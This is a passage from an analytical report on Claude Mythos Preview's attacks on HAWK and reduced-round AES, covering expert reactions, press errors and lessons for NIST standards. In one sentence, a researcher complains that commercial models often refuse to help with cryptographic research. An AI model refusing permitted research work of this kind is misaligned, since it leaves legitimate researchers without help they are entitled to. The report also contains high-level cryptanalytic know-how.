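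Ducas also said that three or four earlier attacks by other researchers had come very close. The article doesn't list them. One may be a method that Cong Ling, a co-author of the failed polynomial-time attack, presented with colleagues at Eurocrypt earlier in 2026. In a forum post of 30 July, which Saarinen reproduces in his August slides, Ling wrote that the method potentially reduces key recovery in HAWK to a lattice problem in dimension n. For HAWK-512, n is 512, compared with a dimension of 257 in Anthropic's attack.

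### What remained of the competition

After the team's notice, NIST updated its candidate page to say that "the submission team has withdrawn HAWK" from the process. NIST did not rule on the attack or remove HAWK itself. The third round was due to last about two years, so the designers could have waited for NIST's verdict. But changes to third-round schemes were due by 14 August, according to Project Eleven, a company working on quantum-resistant security for digital assets. That was 16 days after the withdrawal, which left little time to analyse a new design, even counting the weeks since June.

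The other eight candidates stayed in the third round. NIST had selected them together with HAWK in May, and none of them uses lattices:

- MAYO, QR-UOV, SNOVA and UOV rely on the difficulty of solving systems of quadratic equations in many variables.
- FAEST, MQOM and SDitH build a signature from a proof that the signer knows a secret, without revealing the secret.
- SQIsign uses isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves.

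The attack on HAWK does not apply to these schemes, because they have no hidden lattice basis to recover. But the round lost HAWK, which Saarinen notes many people had seen as Falcon's successor. NIST's next conference on post-quantum standards is due in the first half of 2027.

HAWK's team does not appear to have proposed a revised version by early December 2026. Ducas told Leiden University that more research was needed, and that leaving the competition gave the researchers time to do it without rushing to produce a standard.

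## How cryptographers judged the results

### Which result mattered more

Most cryptographers who commented thought the HAWK attack mattered more than the AES one. Matthew Green, writing on Cryptography Engineering, found the two very different in quality. HAWK had a real chance of becoming a standard until the attack, and anyone can run the attack against the practice size. He called the AES attack "a small increment in our knowledge", interesting mainly for its technique.

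Specialists in symmetric ciphers, in which both sides share one key, disagreed about the AES attack. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026), who co-designed the hash function BLAKE3, considered it noteworthy because new results on AES are so rare, but thought it perhaps more significant that Mythos Preview had found nothing stronger. The lack of a stronger attack is weak evidence that AES is strong, because the searches Anthropic described were on five, six and seven rounds.

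Jon Callas, who helped design the block cipher Threefish, was harsher. He agreed that the attack was a real result but said it would not have been publishable if a human had found it. That is hard to accept, since Bardeh and Rijmen published a slower seven-round attack in 2022. He compared the model to a dog that plays checkers, which is amazing to watch even though it always loses. He also thought an older attack on full AES-256, with about 2^100 steps, was better. He was probably remembering a 2009 attack, which is not comparable to this one because it assumes the victim encrypts data under several related keys.

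Cong Ling, whose own two attempts on HAWK had fallen short, reacted most strongly. He wrote on NIST's mailing list on 30 July that this was "a historic moment in cryptology: AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis". Saarinen quoted the post in his August talk and compared it to security professionals' reaction a year earlier, when they began to admit that models were better than them at finding software flaws.

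Two successes from an unknown number of attempts can't establish Anthropic's claim that Claude could do cryptographic research "at the level of top experts". Green was more measured, saying that in his experience models can understand, combine and extend existing attacks, but in advanced research they still go abruptly from helpful to clueless. He added that models keep getting further before this happens.

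Marin Ivezic, the consultant who wrote *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*, was one of some experts who had not expected models to get this far. In June 2025 he had argued that AI would attack implementations and people but "never the math". He had been thinking of neural networks trained on encrypted data, which still can't break a good cipher. He conceded that he had given only two sentences to the possibility that a model would read the literature and do mathematics, which is how Mythos Preview found both attacks.

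### Thoroughness or invention

Green mainly observed that the HAWK attack extended well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. He thought AI would excel at this kind of thorough search. The lattice specialists mostly agreed. Van Gent told Leiden University that, in hindsight, only "one modest step" had been missing from his work with Pulles. Ducas said the last step is often easier than finding the right direction, because the researcher already knows where to go.

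Ivezic pointed out that much human cryptanalysis, like the AES attack, also consists of finding one missing connection between published results. The attack's history supports him, because the 2010 and 2013 papers it builds on also improved an existing method, and nobody dismissed them as merely thorough.

The missing step in the HAWK attack also looks smaller now than it did in 2025, when van Gent and Pulles took the apparent difficulty of finding another automorphism as a reason to trust the scheme. Specialists had most of the components for about a year without completing the attack. But they had already published the idea that a new automorphism would be useful, so Mythos Preview didn't have to discover it.

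As evidence that the direction was the harder part, the Leiden article says that a human reached similar results later the same week. It doesn't name the person, but the description fits the attack by Mureau and Pellet-Mary, which appeared two days after Anthropic's. Their attack is considerably weaker than Anthropic's, so "similar" overstates the match. Their work still suggests that people would soon have weakened HAWK without AI, though perhaps not by as much.

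The AES run is better evidence than the HAWK run that a model can choose a research direction, because in the published session Mythos Preview itself decided to look beyond patterns built from XOR. The choice was a small one within a well-developed line of attack, and Bao and colleagues made much the same one. Neither result shows that a model can found a new branch of cryptanalysis, which very few human researchers have done.

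### What should count as evidence

Green considers verification the new bottleneck. Models have given him surprising answers to questions he had worked on for years, but he thinks they are better at producing convincing results than correct ones. The HAWK attack largely avoids this problem because a sceptic can run it. To check the AES attack, the sceptic has to follow the argument and trust the estimates.

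Formal verification can replace some of that trust, but Green warned that a machine-checked proof is only as useful as the theorem it proves, and an expert often has to check the theorem's wording. For example, the Lean theorem in the AES paper does not apply directly to the attack, and even the careful walkthrough *An improved attack on 7-round AES* misstated what the theorem covers.

On NIST's mailing list, Saarinen argued that AI-assisted cryptanalysis should always come with either a machine-checkable proof or a working demonstration against a scaled-down target. The HAWK attack meets this standard, and the AES attack partly meets it through the runs on a miniature cipher.

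However, a demonstration at one small size can mislead. The supposed polynomial-time attack on HAWK sometimes succeeded on a tiny key, and Saarinen could see the problem only by comparing sizes. A useful demonstration should therefore cover several sizes and measure how the work increases. People devised that attack, which is a good reason to apply the same standard to all cryptanalysis.

Daniel Apon wanted the field to agree on rules for judging AI-generated claims. His model was computer scientist Scott Aaronson's 2008 list of ten signs that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is wrong, which helps experts decide what not to read. The signs include ignoring earlier work, conflicting with a known impossibility result and using techniques that seem too weak for the problem.

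Such a list would need revising for AI. Another of Aaronson's signs is that the authors don't use TeX, the standard typesetting system for mathematics, but a language model can produce a well-typeset paper with a full bibliography in minutes. Checking for conflicts with known results is still useful. The HAWK attack was correct, but the sign about weak techniques could have counted against it because it relies mostly on linear algebra and existing algorithms.

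In August, a claim with much higher stakes showed what a machine-checked proof can do. Daniel Simon, whose work in the 1990s had helped inspire Shor's algorithm, announced a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. If correct, it might have undermined the lattice standards. Readers soon found errors in two of his lemmas, but those might have been fixable. According to an update to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026), Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry showed on 15 August that the algorithm itself could not work.

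Bernstein (2026) reported a computer-checked proof that the algorithm's cost, divided by its chance of success, is at least 2^(n/9), which is exponential in n. The statement is short and precise, so Green's worry about the wording matters less here than for the AES theorem.

### When two confirmations count as one

Cryptographers usually trust a result more when two people check it separately. In 2024, Yilei Chen announced a quantum algorithm that threatened lattice cryptography, and within eight days Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had independently found the same error in it. Ivezic argued in *When Two Cryptographers Independently Confirm a Break, Ask Which Model They Used* (2026) that such agreement is weaker evidence if both people use the same AI model, because a flaw in the model may lead both to miss the same error.

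Ivezic's main example was a pair of papers on unclonable encryption, a quantum scheme that prevents an attacker from splitting one ciphertext into two usable copies. The papers appeared three hours and 18 minutes apart on 23 July. Both credited GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas, although one author redirected the model every two hours and the other team used software that made it criticise its own solutions. Ivezic admitted that the papers show only that one model can lead different people to the same correct answer. No one has tested whether it would also make them miss the same error.

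He also considered the objection that human reviewers were never fully independent, since they learn from the same books and teachers. He answered that people with similar training still make different mistakes, while users of one model all rely on the same training data and everything else that shaped it.

This concern applies much more to AES than to HAWK. A valid signature made with a recovered HAWK key is convincing whichever model wrote the program, but for AES, a language model tested work that a language model had produced. Saarinen uses models from different companies to check one another, which should reduce the risk of a shared mistake.

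Ivezic wants every early cryptanalysis paper to end with two sections, one listing who found what and the other describing how thoroughly anyone has checked each claim. He took the idea from a note on Simon's algorithm by Michael David Gardiner, who wrote that nobody else had yet checked his central new theorem. Such a specific disclosure is more useful to readers than a general statement that the author used AI.

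### Credit and peer review

The HAWK paper lists only Straznickas and Weis, who ran the model and checked its work, as authors. This follows the field's conventions. According to Ivezic, the journal of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) does not accept AI tools as authors. The association's policy on AI use for its main conferences, in place since May 2025, requires papers with substantial generated content to include an appendix listing the tools, versions and prompts. Anthropic has published prompts for AES but not for HAWK.

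These rules cover formal submissions, but researchers now argue over many claims in preprints, forum posts and circulated notes. Apon, evidently joking, listed himself, "Mr. Claude" and "Mrs. GPT" as authors on his note about Simon's algorithm. No rule requires researchers to disclose in such notes how much the models contributed.

Ducas is concerned about the less visible work of classifying, comparing and unifying old results so that others can use them. Mathematicians do this constantly, but he thinks AI has not yet acquired the habit. Aumasson sees the same need in symmetric cryptanalysis, where too many papers use their own notation for fundamentally the same technique. If models add results faster than people organise them, it will become harder to tell what is new and who deserves credit.

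The number of papers was already a problem before the HAWK attack. In October 2025 the board of the IACR heard that half of the latest batch of submissions to its preprint archive had been rejected as AI-produced, and decided it needed a formal policy. By the summer of 2026, members were debating "IACR in the Age of AI" on the association's forum. The physics and mathematics preprint server arXiv went further, with a year's suspension possible for authors who submit unchecked model output, such as invented references, as CERN Courier (2026) reported in July. That may deter careless authors, but it won't catch subtle errors in a polished paper.

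Few people can judge such papers, so the same ones often have to do it. One of them is Apon, director of cryptography at the defence company Anduril and formerly of NIST. *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU* (2026) records that in May he helped refute a paper whose supposed attack on ML-KEM, NIST's standard for agreeing on secret keys, targeted a quantity that did not depend on the secret key. In June he helped find the mistake in the polynomial-time attack on HAWK, in July he checked Anthropic's attack, and in August he worked on Simon's claim. Qtonic Quantum reports his warning that nobody can afford to run their own verifier against every new claim.

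Correct papers could overwhelm reviewers too. An applied cryptographer who commented on Green's post argued that conferences have long published useful but unsurprising work, such as a secure combination of two known protocols. If a model can write such a paper in a few hours, with a proof and working software, such papers will be valued less, even those people write without AI.

Peer review was already missing some errors. Saarinen noted that the full versions of some conference papers run to 80 pages, including 50 pages of proofs that reviewers don't have to read. Aumasson asked language models to look for mistakes in security proofs from the Eurocrypt 2026 conference, and they found problems in most of the proofs. The theorems may still be true even though their published proofs were wrong. So although models create work for reviewers, they may also take over some of it. Saarinen predicts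 that conferences will start to require machine-checkable proofs when a proof is a paper's main contribution.

That would favour researchers with access to the best models. Saarinen complained that commercial models often refuse to help with cryptographic research and compared the restrictions to the US government's attempts to control cryptography in the 1990s. He called for powerful open models so that companies and governments don't decide who can check a result.

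### Symmetric ciphers and public-key schemes

Green expects AI to threaten public-key cryptography more than symmetric ciphers. A public-key scheme needs a mathematical problem that is easy in one direction and hard in the other, with a secret shortcut for the owner of the key. People have found only a handful of suitable problems, all highly structured. Green thinks too few researchers have studied even the older ones, such as the problem behind RSA, for anyone to be sure that no better attack exists. A symmetric cipher needs no secret shortcut, so its designers can make it as messy as they like.

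Aumasson extended the argument with the example of BLAKE3, which is a long sequence of XORs, additions and bit rotations. XOR and addition follow different rules, so mixing them destroys patterns that either would preserve alone. He argued that nearly every attack on such designs is a form of differential cryptanalysis, which people have already explored extensively, and that attackers often have to find useful patterns by experiment. He made an exception for hash functions such as Poseidon, which have a clean algebraic structure because they must work efficiently inside certain cryptographic proofs.

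The HAWK attack fits this account very well because it exploits a symmetry of HAWK's ring. The AES attack also fits, because it exploits the inversion formula in the S-box, one of the most orderly parts of the cipher. But AES is a symmetric cipher, so symmetric ciphers can have structure too.

Anthropic's other results fit Aumasson's view less well. LEA, like BLAKE3, uses only additions, rotations and XORs, yet Anthropic reported a practical attack on 13 of its 24 rounds, where earlier attacks had been far from practical. On Poseidon, which Aumasson considered more exposed, the gain was less than a factor of ten. LEA has received much less attention than AES, so the amount of earlier scrutiny may matter as much as the structure. Anthropic has published too little about either attack to settle the question.

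Designers of symmetric ciphers also have the advantage of being able to add rounds. The LEA attack leaves 11 rounds untouched, and adding a few more would make the cipher only somewhat slower, whereas HAWK's designers had no such easy repair.

Aumasson predicted that language models would not break any established cryptographic scheme, but his reasons concern symmetric algorithms and give little support to the prediction for public-key ones. In his August talk, Saarinen described a busy year for attacks on the public-key scheme McEliece. Most of the new attacks would still take more than 2^256 operations against the standardized version. Another efficiently distinguishes a McEliece public key from random data. The researchers behind it conjectured that it might also lead to decryption, but they had not tested this from end to end, and Saarinen had found no convincing evidence either way.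 The only work he credited to AI was his own extension of another attack, so human researchers were also finding new weaknesses in the structure of public-key schemes.

In the 2023 thread *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?* on NIST's mailing list, Bas Westerbaan pointed out that even a future AI won't find a much faster solution to a problem if none exists. This is compatible with Green's view, because cryptographers don't know which of their problems have undiscovered shortcuts, and AI will make it quicker to find any that exist.

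Hash-based signatures such as SLH-DSA avoid most of this uncertainty. They are public-key signatures, but their security rests on hash functions, which have little structure to exploit. The developer waxwing predicted many more AI attacks on post-quantum schemes but very few on hash-based ones. Their drawback is size, since even the smallest SLH-DSA signature is 7,856 bytes, 14 times the size of a HAWK-512 signature.

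## What the press reported and what it got wrong

Most news reports made clear that neither result affected encryption in use, but their headlines often left this out. Someone who read only the headline could easily have concluded that AI had broken the encryption on their phone.

### Headlines and the articles beneath them

The New York Times published its report on 28 July, the day of the announcement. A Slashdot discussion page with the same headline, *Anthropic AI Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*, reproduces long extracts. The Times said that banking and communication systems faced no immediate risk and that Mythos Preview had attacked a "watered-down version" of AES. But it led with AES and introduced HAWK later as "another improved attack", although most cryptographers ranked the HAWK attack above the AES one.

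The Times also said that researchers test weakened ciphers to find out whether more powerful computers could someday crack the real ones. In fact, they do it mainly to measure the full ciphers' safety margin against new mathematical techniques.

Anthropic told the Times that independent cryptographers had reviewed the AES attack specifically. Its own announcement says only that unnamed academics confirmed its findings. Anthropic didn't name the cryptographers to the Times either, so outsiders can't ask them what they checked.

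Other headlines were further from the articles beneath them. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, continued with the words "that secure the internet". HAWK wasn't securing the internet, and the new attack doesn't work on the version of AES that does. The Decoder said so in its summary. The Next Web's headline, *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, also left out the seven rounds, which appeared in the article's first paragraph. In Pakistan, Shah's *Claude Mythos Preview uncovers flaws in cryptographic security* (2026) introduced the algorithms as "long deemed secure". That hardly fits HAWK, which its designers first published in 2022. NIST was still asking for more analysis of it in May 2026.

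In the headline of *Claude Mythos Preview отказался работать по скрипту*, published on the Russian site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) claimed that the model had refused to follow its script and "accidentally hacked a modern encryption system" (in translation). The attack was not accidental, because a researcher had asked for an attack on seven-round AES and refused to let the model change targets. The article itself described the cipher as simplified and said there was no immediate threat.

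Live Science's *AI found a weakness*, published on 7 August, had the question "is your data under threat?" in its headline and the answer directly underneath: "No, AI hasn't cracked the encryption protecting your bank account."

Some outlets were accurate in the headline too. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* (2026) specified that the AES attack was on a reduced-round version. The Hacker News used the word "cracked", but specified a "post-quantum test scheme" and a "7-round AES attack". The Lebanese daily L'Orient Today was the most restrained. Its *Anthropic's Claude Mythos puts cryptography to the test* called both weaknesses "theoretical", which slightly understates the HAWK attack, since Anthropic's program recovers real keys at the practice size.

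### Confusion about the targets

On 29 July, 辰逸 (2026), a user of an investment forum, wrote that Mythos "has just found a way to break post-quantum encryption". HAWK produces signatures and doesn't encrypt anything, so someone who broke it could impersonate the owner of a key but couldn't read anyone's messages. The difference matters because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them years later if the encryption fails. In addition, nobody had deployed HAWK.

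Writers who knew more about the subject made a milder version of the same mistake. *Mythos Weakened a Post-Quantum Cipher for $100,000* (Chen, 2026) and Cryptopolitan's *A Not-Even-Public AI Just Cracked a Government-Grade Cipher* both called HAWK a cipher in their headlines. "Government-grade" is also wrong, because NIST was still evaluating HAWK and had not adopted it. The CyberSec Guru, a small security blog, did better in *Claude AI Finds New Weaknesses in Post-Quantum Cryptography and AES*, which explained the difference between signing and encrypting and rejected claims that AI had broken post-quantum encryption or "cracked AES".

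The AES claim was the more alarming one, though Mythos Preview had only sped up an existing attack on seven rounds. Matthew Green wrote on Cryptography Engineering that most people hear "attack on AES" and panic. 辰逸 wrote in a forum post that Mythos had "cracked two different encryption systems", the second of which protects emails and bank transactions, and added only near the end that both were test versions.

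More careful reports still got details of the AES attack wrong. CyberScoop's *Here’s what Anthropic found when it turned Mythos loose on encryption algorithms* rightly called the attack purely theoretical, but said it needs "over 400 octillion messages". It needs 2^105, which is about 40,000 octillion, or a hundred times as many. CyberScoop also wrote that the model's shortcut had eliminated the lookups in the memory table. The attacker still looks up every guess, but no longer has to repeat the lookups for each of the 256 possible values of one key byte.

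TweakTown's *Claude AI cracks post-quantum security test in under four hours* mixed up the two results. According to the article, Claude attacked a version of HAWK "with only seven rounds". HAWK has no rounds; the seven-round target was AES-128. The site's automated question-and-answer feature then repeated the mistake as a fact about HAWK-256.

The "under four hours" in that headline is how long the finished program took to run against HAWK-256, the practice target. Mythos Preview had needed about 60 hours to develop the attack. *Claude Mythos Breaks HAWK-256*, a forum post by CryptoKatie (2026), took the running time as a sign that the attack was moving into "'practical exploit' territory". But nobody was using HAWK-256, and the attack would take far longer on the sizes proposed for use. By the usual sieve estimate, each search for a shortest vector takes about 2^37 times as much work for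 HAWK-512 as for HAWK-256. The same server would need tens of millions of years to break HAWK-512, even if it had enough memory.

Cryptopolitan overcorrected by writing that HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 "are unaffected", although the figures it then gave show otherwise. Nobody can break either size, but the designers withdrew the scheme because both sizes had fallen below their proposed security levels.

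Cryptopolitan also wrote that the model "found the bug more quickly than its own creators could verify", but the weakness is in HAWK's design, not in anyone's code. The confusion is understandable, because Mythos Preview was already known for finding software bugs. Anthropic also wrote in its announcement that security teams were struggling to keep up with the bugs that models find, and predicted that academic cryptographers would soon have the same problem. The Next Web clearly explained the difference between the two situations.

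### Halved work and a one-day collapse

The attack on HAWK roughly halves the block size, which lowers the estimated work for HAWK-512 from 2^150 to 2^108, a factor of more than four trillion. 辰逸 took the announcement to mean that HAWK was now "twice as easy to crack", and Qtonic Quantum made the same mistake when it wrote that the attack "cuts roughly in half the work needed". Halving the work would lower the estimate only to 2^149.

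Unlike most of the errors in the coverage, this one greatly understates the result. A scheme that had become only twice as easy to break would still have been in the competition. Anthropic's phrase "cutting its key strength in half" probably caused much of the confusion, because readers naturally take "strength" to mean the effort an attacker needs. Qtonic Quantum gave the correct exponents in its next paragraph, so it evidently knew the numbers but described them incorrectly.

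Reports of HAWK's quick withdrawal could also mislead. DoNews' *Claude发现HAWK后量子签名漏洞致其退出NIST标准*, a Chinese news brief, reported that the flaw had led the developers to withdraw HAWK "the next day" (in translation). That matches the public timeline, but Qtonic Quantum pointed out that the designers had known about the attack since June.

The Next Web and The Decoder repeated another comparison from Anthropic, that experts had reviewed HAWK for two years and Mythos Preview found the weakness in 60 hours. The two periods aren't comparable. The reviewers had many other schemes to examine, and few of them worked on HAWK full time. The 60 hours are the elapsed time for several copies of a model working at once, starting from published methods. The two-year figure is also wrong, because the two rounds of review lasted nearly three years.

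### "A weakened AES toy"

Many readers made the opposite mistake and dismissed the results altogether. One Slashdot commenter compared them to claiming "I just ran 100m faster than Usain Bolt" after redefining the metre and the second. Others called the work marketing. A commenter on a zkSecurity news page described the targets as "a weakened AES toy and a fresh paper scheme".

Some of this scepticism is justified. Anthropic has a commercial interest in impressive results, and an improvement of a few hundred times makes no practical difference to an attack that nobody can run. Another zkSecurity commenter thought the HAWK attack was the only real result and the AES one just got Anthropic a bigger headline. That comment is harsh on the AES work but describes much of the coverage rather well.

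The comparison with Bolt is unfair because Anthropic did not invent its own easy targets. Vincent Rijmen, who co-designed AES, had published an attack on the same seven rounds in 2022. HAWK's own designers chose HAWK-256 as a target for cryptanalysts, and the mathematics of the attack also applies to their larger sizes. A Slashdot commenter was therefore wrong to write that the attacks were new only because "no competent cryptographer would even have attempted that".

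Another commenter thought the AES result was "just code optimization" that made each check 200 to 1,000 times faster. By the paper's count of table lookups, each check is only about three times as fast. The rest of the gain comes from making 256 times fewer checks, which took a new idea.

Marketing also can't explain why HAWK's designers withdrew their own scheme, since they had nothing to gain from flattering Anthropic. Qtonic Quantum made a similar argument from Luo's separate attack, which he produced with a competing company's model. That attack is weaker evidence than the designers' decision, because both attacks came from people using AI, who have some interest in showing that it works.

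One Slashdot commenter got the AES result about right. He wrote that seven-round AES was now "8 bits more broken than it already was", and that this was interesting but didn't reduce the safety margin.

### Glenn Gerstell's question

Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the US National Security Agency (NSA) who helped write a report on cryptology in 2022, gave the most prominent warning in the coverage. He told the Times that people constantly underestimate how powerful future models will be and how soon they will arrive, so he asked, "are we really comfortable that two years from now strong encryption won't be threatened?"

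He acknowledged that mathematicians would say strong encryption should be impossible to break in any meaningful time with current computing power. But he was concerned about the medium term, before either quantum computers or quantum-proof cryptography arrives, and thought it would be wrong to dismiss what future models might be able to do in that time.

Gerstell did not claim that Mythos Preview had come close to breaking AES, or that a later model would. He didn't say how likely a break was or how it might happen. He had been the agency's general counsel, its chief lawyer, so his judgement is worth more on how governments should prepare for an uncertain threat than on whether a particular cipher will be broken.

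The pace of progress gives Gerstell's worry some support. According to Antipov, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic said that models had failed a year earlier at problems he could solve as a teenager. Gerstell spoke of "strong encryption" in general, but Green expects AI to find more weaknesses in public-key schemes than in ciphers like AES. Gerstell's worry is therefore more plausible for the public-key systems that the world is now replacing than for AES.

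Antipov made two small changes when he paraphrased Gerstell. He presented the point about current computing power as Gerstell's own view, although Gerstell had attributed it to mathematicians, and he changed "two years" to "several years".

### Cryptocurrency prices

Chen asked, "Are your Bitcoins safe?" and explained that neither result breaks anything people use. The cryptocurrency site Cryptopolitan pointed out that Bitcoin has never used HAWK. Bitcoin owners sign transactions with two related elliptic-curve schemes, ECDSA and Schnorr. BIP-360, a proposal to protect Bitcoin against quantum computers, relies on ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, which the HAWK attack doesn't affect.

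Bitcoin's price does not appear to have reacted in July. The same issue of Cryptopolitan's newsletter reported that Microsoft's shares rose 8 per cent and Meta's fell about 9 per cent after their earnings reports, but it mentioned no move in Bitcoin. Bitcoin did fall sharply in December, after a different announcement.

### Corrections and outdated reports

The withdrawal on 29 July made some articles out of date. The Hacker News had reported that HAWK was still a candidate, and added an update later the same day. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), a short summary of the Hacker News article, kept the line that HAWK "remains a candidate". Antipov still described it as a possible future standard on 30 July, and Live Science wrote on 7 August that NIST was evaluating it. DoNews had reported the withdrawal on 30 July, in a brief labelled as AI-generated.

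Anthropic edited its announcement on 29 July, but only to correct an academic affiliation. The edit probably replaced the University of Haifa with TU Berlin as a partner on CryptanalysisBench, since early news reports list Haifa and the post now lists TU Berlin. The post still describes HAWK as a third-round candidate.

The Times's figure of 200 to 1,000 times also spread, although Anthropic's figure is 200 to 800. Antipov repeated the Times's figure two days later, and so did several Slashdot commenters. Neither that figure nor TweakTown's reference to a seven-round HAWK appears to have been publicly corrected.

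## Lessons for vetting standards and replacing algorithms

### Whether the process worked

Two rounds of expert review missed a weakness that had been in HAWK from the start, and NIST had promoted the scheme only 11 weeks before its designers withdrew it. Some commentators still took the withdrawal as a sign that the standards process works, because HAWK had no users. Writing for the security company Entrust, Wetmore (2026) argued in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that competitions exist to expose weaknesses before anyone deploys a scheme. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* made the same argument.

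Two schemes in NIST's original post-quantum competition also failed late, both in 2022.

| | Rainbow | SIKE | HAWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Signatures | Agreeing on secret keys | Signatures |
| Hard problem | Quadratic equations in many variables | Isogenies between elliptic curves | Module-LIP |
| Stage reached | Third round, as a finalist | Fourth round | Third round of the additional-signatures process |
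| Effect of the attack | Practical key recovery at the smallest proposed size | Practical key recovery at full size | Large loss of security, but no practical attack on the proposed sizes |

The earlier failures of Rainbow and SIKE were worse than HAWK's. Ward Beullens's attack on Rainbow took about a weekend on a laptop. SIKE had passed three rounds of NIST's evaluation before Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it using extra curve points that its users had to publish. Nobody has shown that the general isogeny problem is easy, and SQIsign, which doesn't reveal such points, is still a candidate. HAWK also failed through a feature of its particular design.

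All three schemes failed before NIST standardized them, but so many late failures suggest that a flaw could also go undetected until after standardization. HAWK probably wouldn't have got that far. NIST had asked for more work on the assumption that failed, and three successful attacks appeared within two weeks in July, with almost two years left in the third round. Researchers were also finding other faults. Dao (2026), in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*, refuted a claim about extra guarantees against dishonest key owners, such as preventing them from making one signature fit two messages. HAWK's verification software barely checked whether a public key was properly formed.

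Timing helped, however, because two of the three July attacks came from AI models that did not exist when HAWK entered the second round in 2024. If the competition had started a few years earlier, NIST might have standardized HAWK before anyone could use such models to examine it.

### AI review before standardization

NIST relies heavily on outside researchers to attack the candidates. In *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, Liu (2025) encouraged them to try to break the schemes and look for errors in their specifications and security proofs. Researchers choose their own targets, so some schemes get much more attention than others. Requiring an AI search of every candidate would at least ensure that each was examined.

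Neither NIST nor the remaining design teams appear to have announced such a requirement by early December 2026. NIST (2026) came closest on 3 December, when it called for a fresh look at its projections because AI was providing "ever more capable analytic tools". According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), those projections concern how long today's quantum-vulnerable algorithms will remain adequate. They do not cover how NIST vets new candidates.

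A search would also need funding. Each July attack cost roughly $100,000, so searching each of the eight remaining candidates once would cost about $800,000. Running three searches per candidate with each of two companies' models would cost about $4.8 million. That is probably small compared with the cost of replacing a failed standard, but it is a lot for the academics who design many of these schemes. Designers also have a reason to stop looking early. AI companies can afford the searches, but they choose which targets to attack and which results to publish.

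Prizes are another option. The McEliece contest paid $10,000 for each of its harder challenges, and Saarinen noted that his five records would have earned $50,000 if he had set them two years earlier. But a $10,000 prize would cover only a tenth of the computing bill for an attack like the one on HAWK, and prizes pay nothing for failed searches. A standards body needs to know about those failures too, so it would have to pay for the searches themselves as well as for any successes.

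A failed search for flaws is stronger evidence that a scheme is secure if the search was likely to find any flaw that existed. Suppose reviewers think there is a 20 per cent chance that a scheme has a serious flaw. Finding nothing lowers that chance to 11 per cent if the search would find half of all such flaws, but only to 18 per cent if it would find a tenth of them.

Nobody knows how often AI models detect undiscovered flaws. Claude Mythos 5's high score on the CryptanalysisBench schemes with known attacks is weak evidence of how it would perform on schemes with no known attack. Both July runs also nearly missed the attacks they eventually found.

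A failed search means little unless the people who ran it describe what they did. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they spent on each. The group had reviewed new work by Anthropic that found no better attack on mainstream schemes using unstructured lattices, which lack the extra symmetry of a ring. It considered this, together with other results in the work that supported such schemes, "meaningful evidence" of their security. The same project did find a new quantum attack on structured lattices, though a wholly impractical one, so its failure on unstructured lattices is more informative than the failure of a search that found nothing anywhere.

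### How long to study a new problem

Cryptographers had studied HAWK's version of module-LIP for only about four years. A longer review of new assumptions would give people more time to find attacks. NIST already takes this into account. According to *NIST Narrows the Field*, NIST dropped the candidate CROSS in May partly because it performed much like SLH-DSA but relied on a less-studied problem.

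Age is an unreliable guide to security, though. UOV dates from 1999, yet an attack published in early 2025 pushed three of its four parameter sets below their security targets. A problem can be old even if few people have examined the version or parameters that a scheme uses. Longer reviews also make people who need small signatures wait. Even on an optimistic schedule, NIST will not standardize any of the remaining candidates before about 2028.

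An extra round still seems reasonable for schemes with new assumptions, particularly SQIsign, whose assumptions NIST had described as relatively novel, along with HAWK's. But NIST should judge how well the round has tested a scheme by how much serious work people have put into attacking it, since two years without a new attack would prove little if few people had looked for one.

### Standards that could fail together

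Two of NIST's three finished post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use structured lattices. The third, SLH-DSA, uses hash functions and is a backup for signatures, but ML-KEM has no finished backup. NIST has chosen HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, for that role. In March 2025, NIST's *HQC Announced as a 4th Round Selection* estimated that the final standard would take about two years. Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* reported on 4 December 2026 that the standard was still unfinished.

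Although HAWK relies on module-LIP, a different hard problem from those behind ML-KEM, ML-DSA and Falcon, all four schemes use the same kind of ring and have the symmetry that Mythos Preview exploited. The attack doesn't carry over to the other three, but a different discovery about these rings might affect several schemes at once. Standards bodies should therefore consider what mathematical structure their schemes share as well as which hard problems they rely on.

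CIRG recommended that NIST and other bodies prioritize standardizing more public-key schemes with diverse designs, "even at some cost in efficiency". Unstructured lattices are one possibility. Their keys are larger because they lack the repetition that made HAWK's keys compact, but the attack relied on that repetition.

Diversity among standards has drawbacks. Each additional standard needs its own software, tests and specialists, and specialists are scarce. An alternative also helps only if it is secure. Rainbow and SIKE, both alternatives to lattices, turned out to be much weaker than the lattice schemes they were meant to back up.

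The eight remaining signature candidates are also less diverse than they look. A fast general method for solving systems of quadratic equations would break five of them (UOV, MAYO, QR-UOV, SNOVA and MQOM). FAEST relies on the security of AES, SDitH on the difficulty of decoding random error-correcting codes, and SQIsign on problems involving isogenies.

### What crypto-agility involves

No review can guarantee that a standard will last, so organisations also need a way to replace one. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025), NIST's main guidance on the subject, defines crypto-agility as the capabilities needed to replace and adapt algorithms while keeping systems secure and running.

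Past replacements of cryptographic algorithms were slow. NIST adopted AES in 2001 but did not disallow its predecessor, Triple DES, until 2024. Researchers found a weakness in the hash function SHA-1 in 2005, and NIST wants it out of use by the end of 2030. The move to post-quantum cryptography is larger than either because it replaces every public-key algorithm in use.

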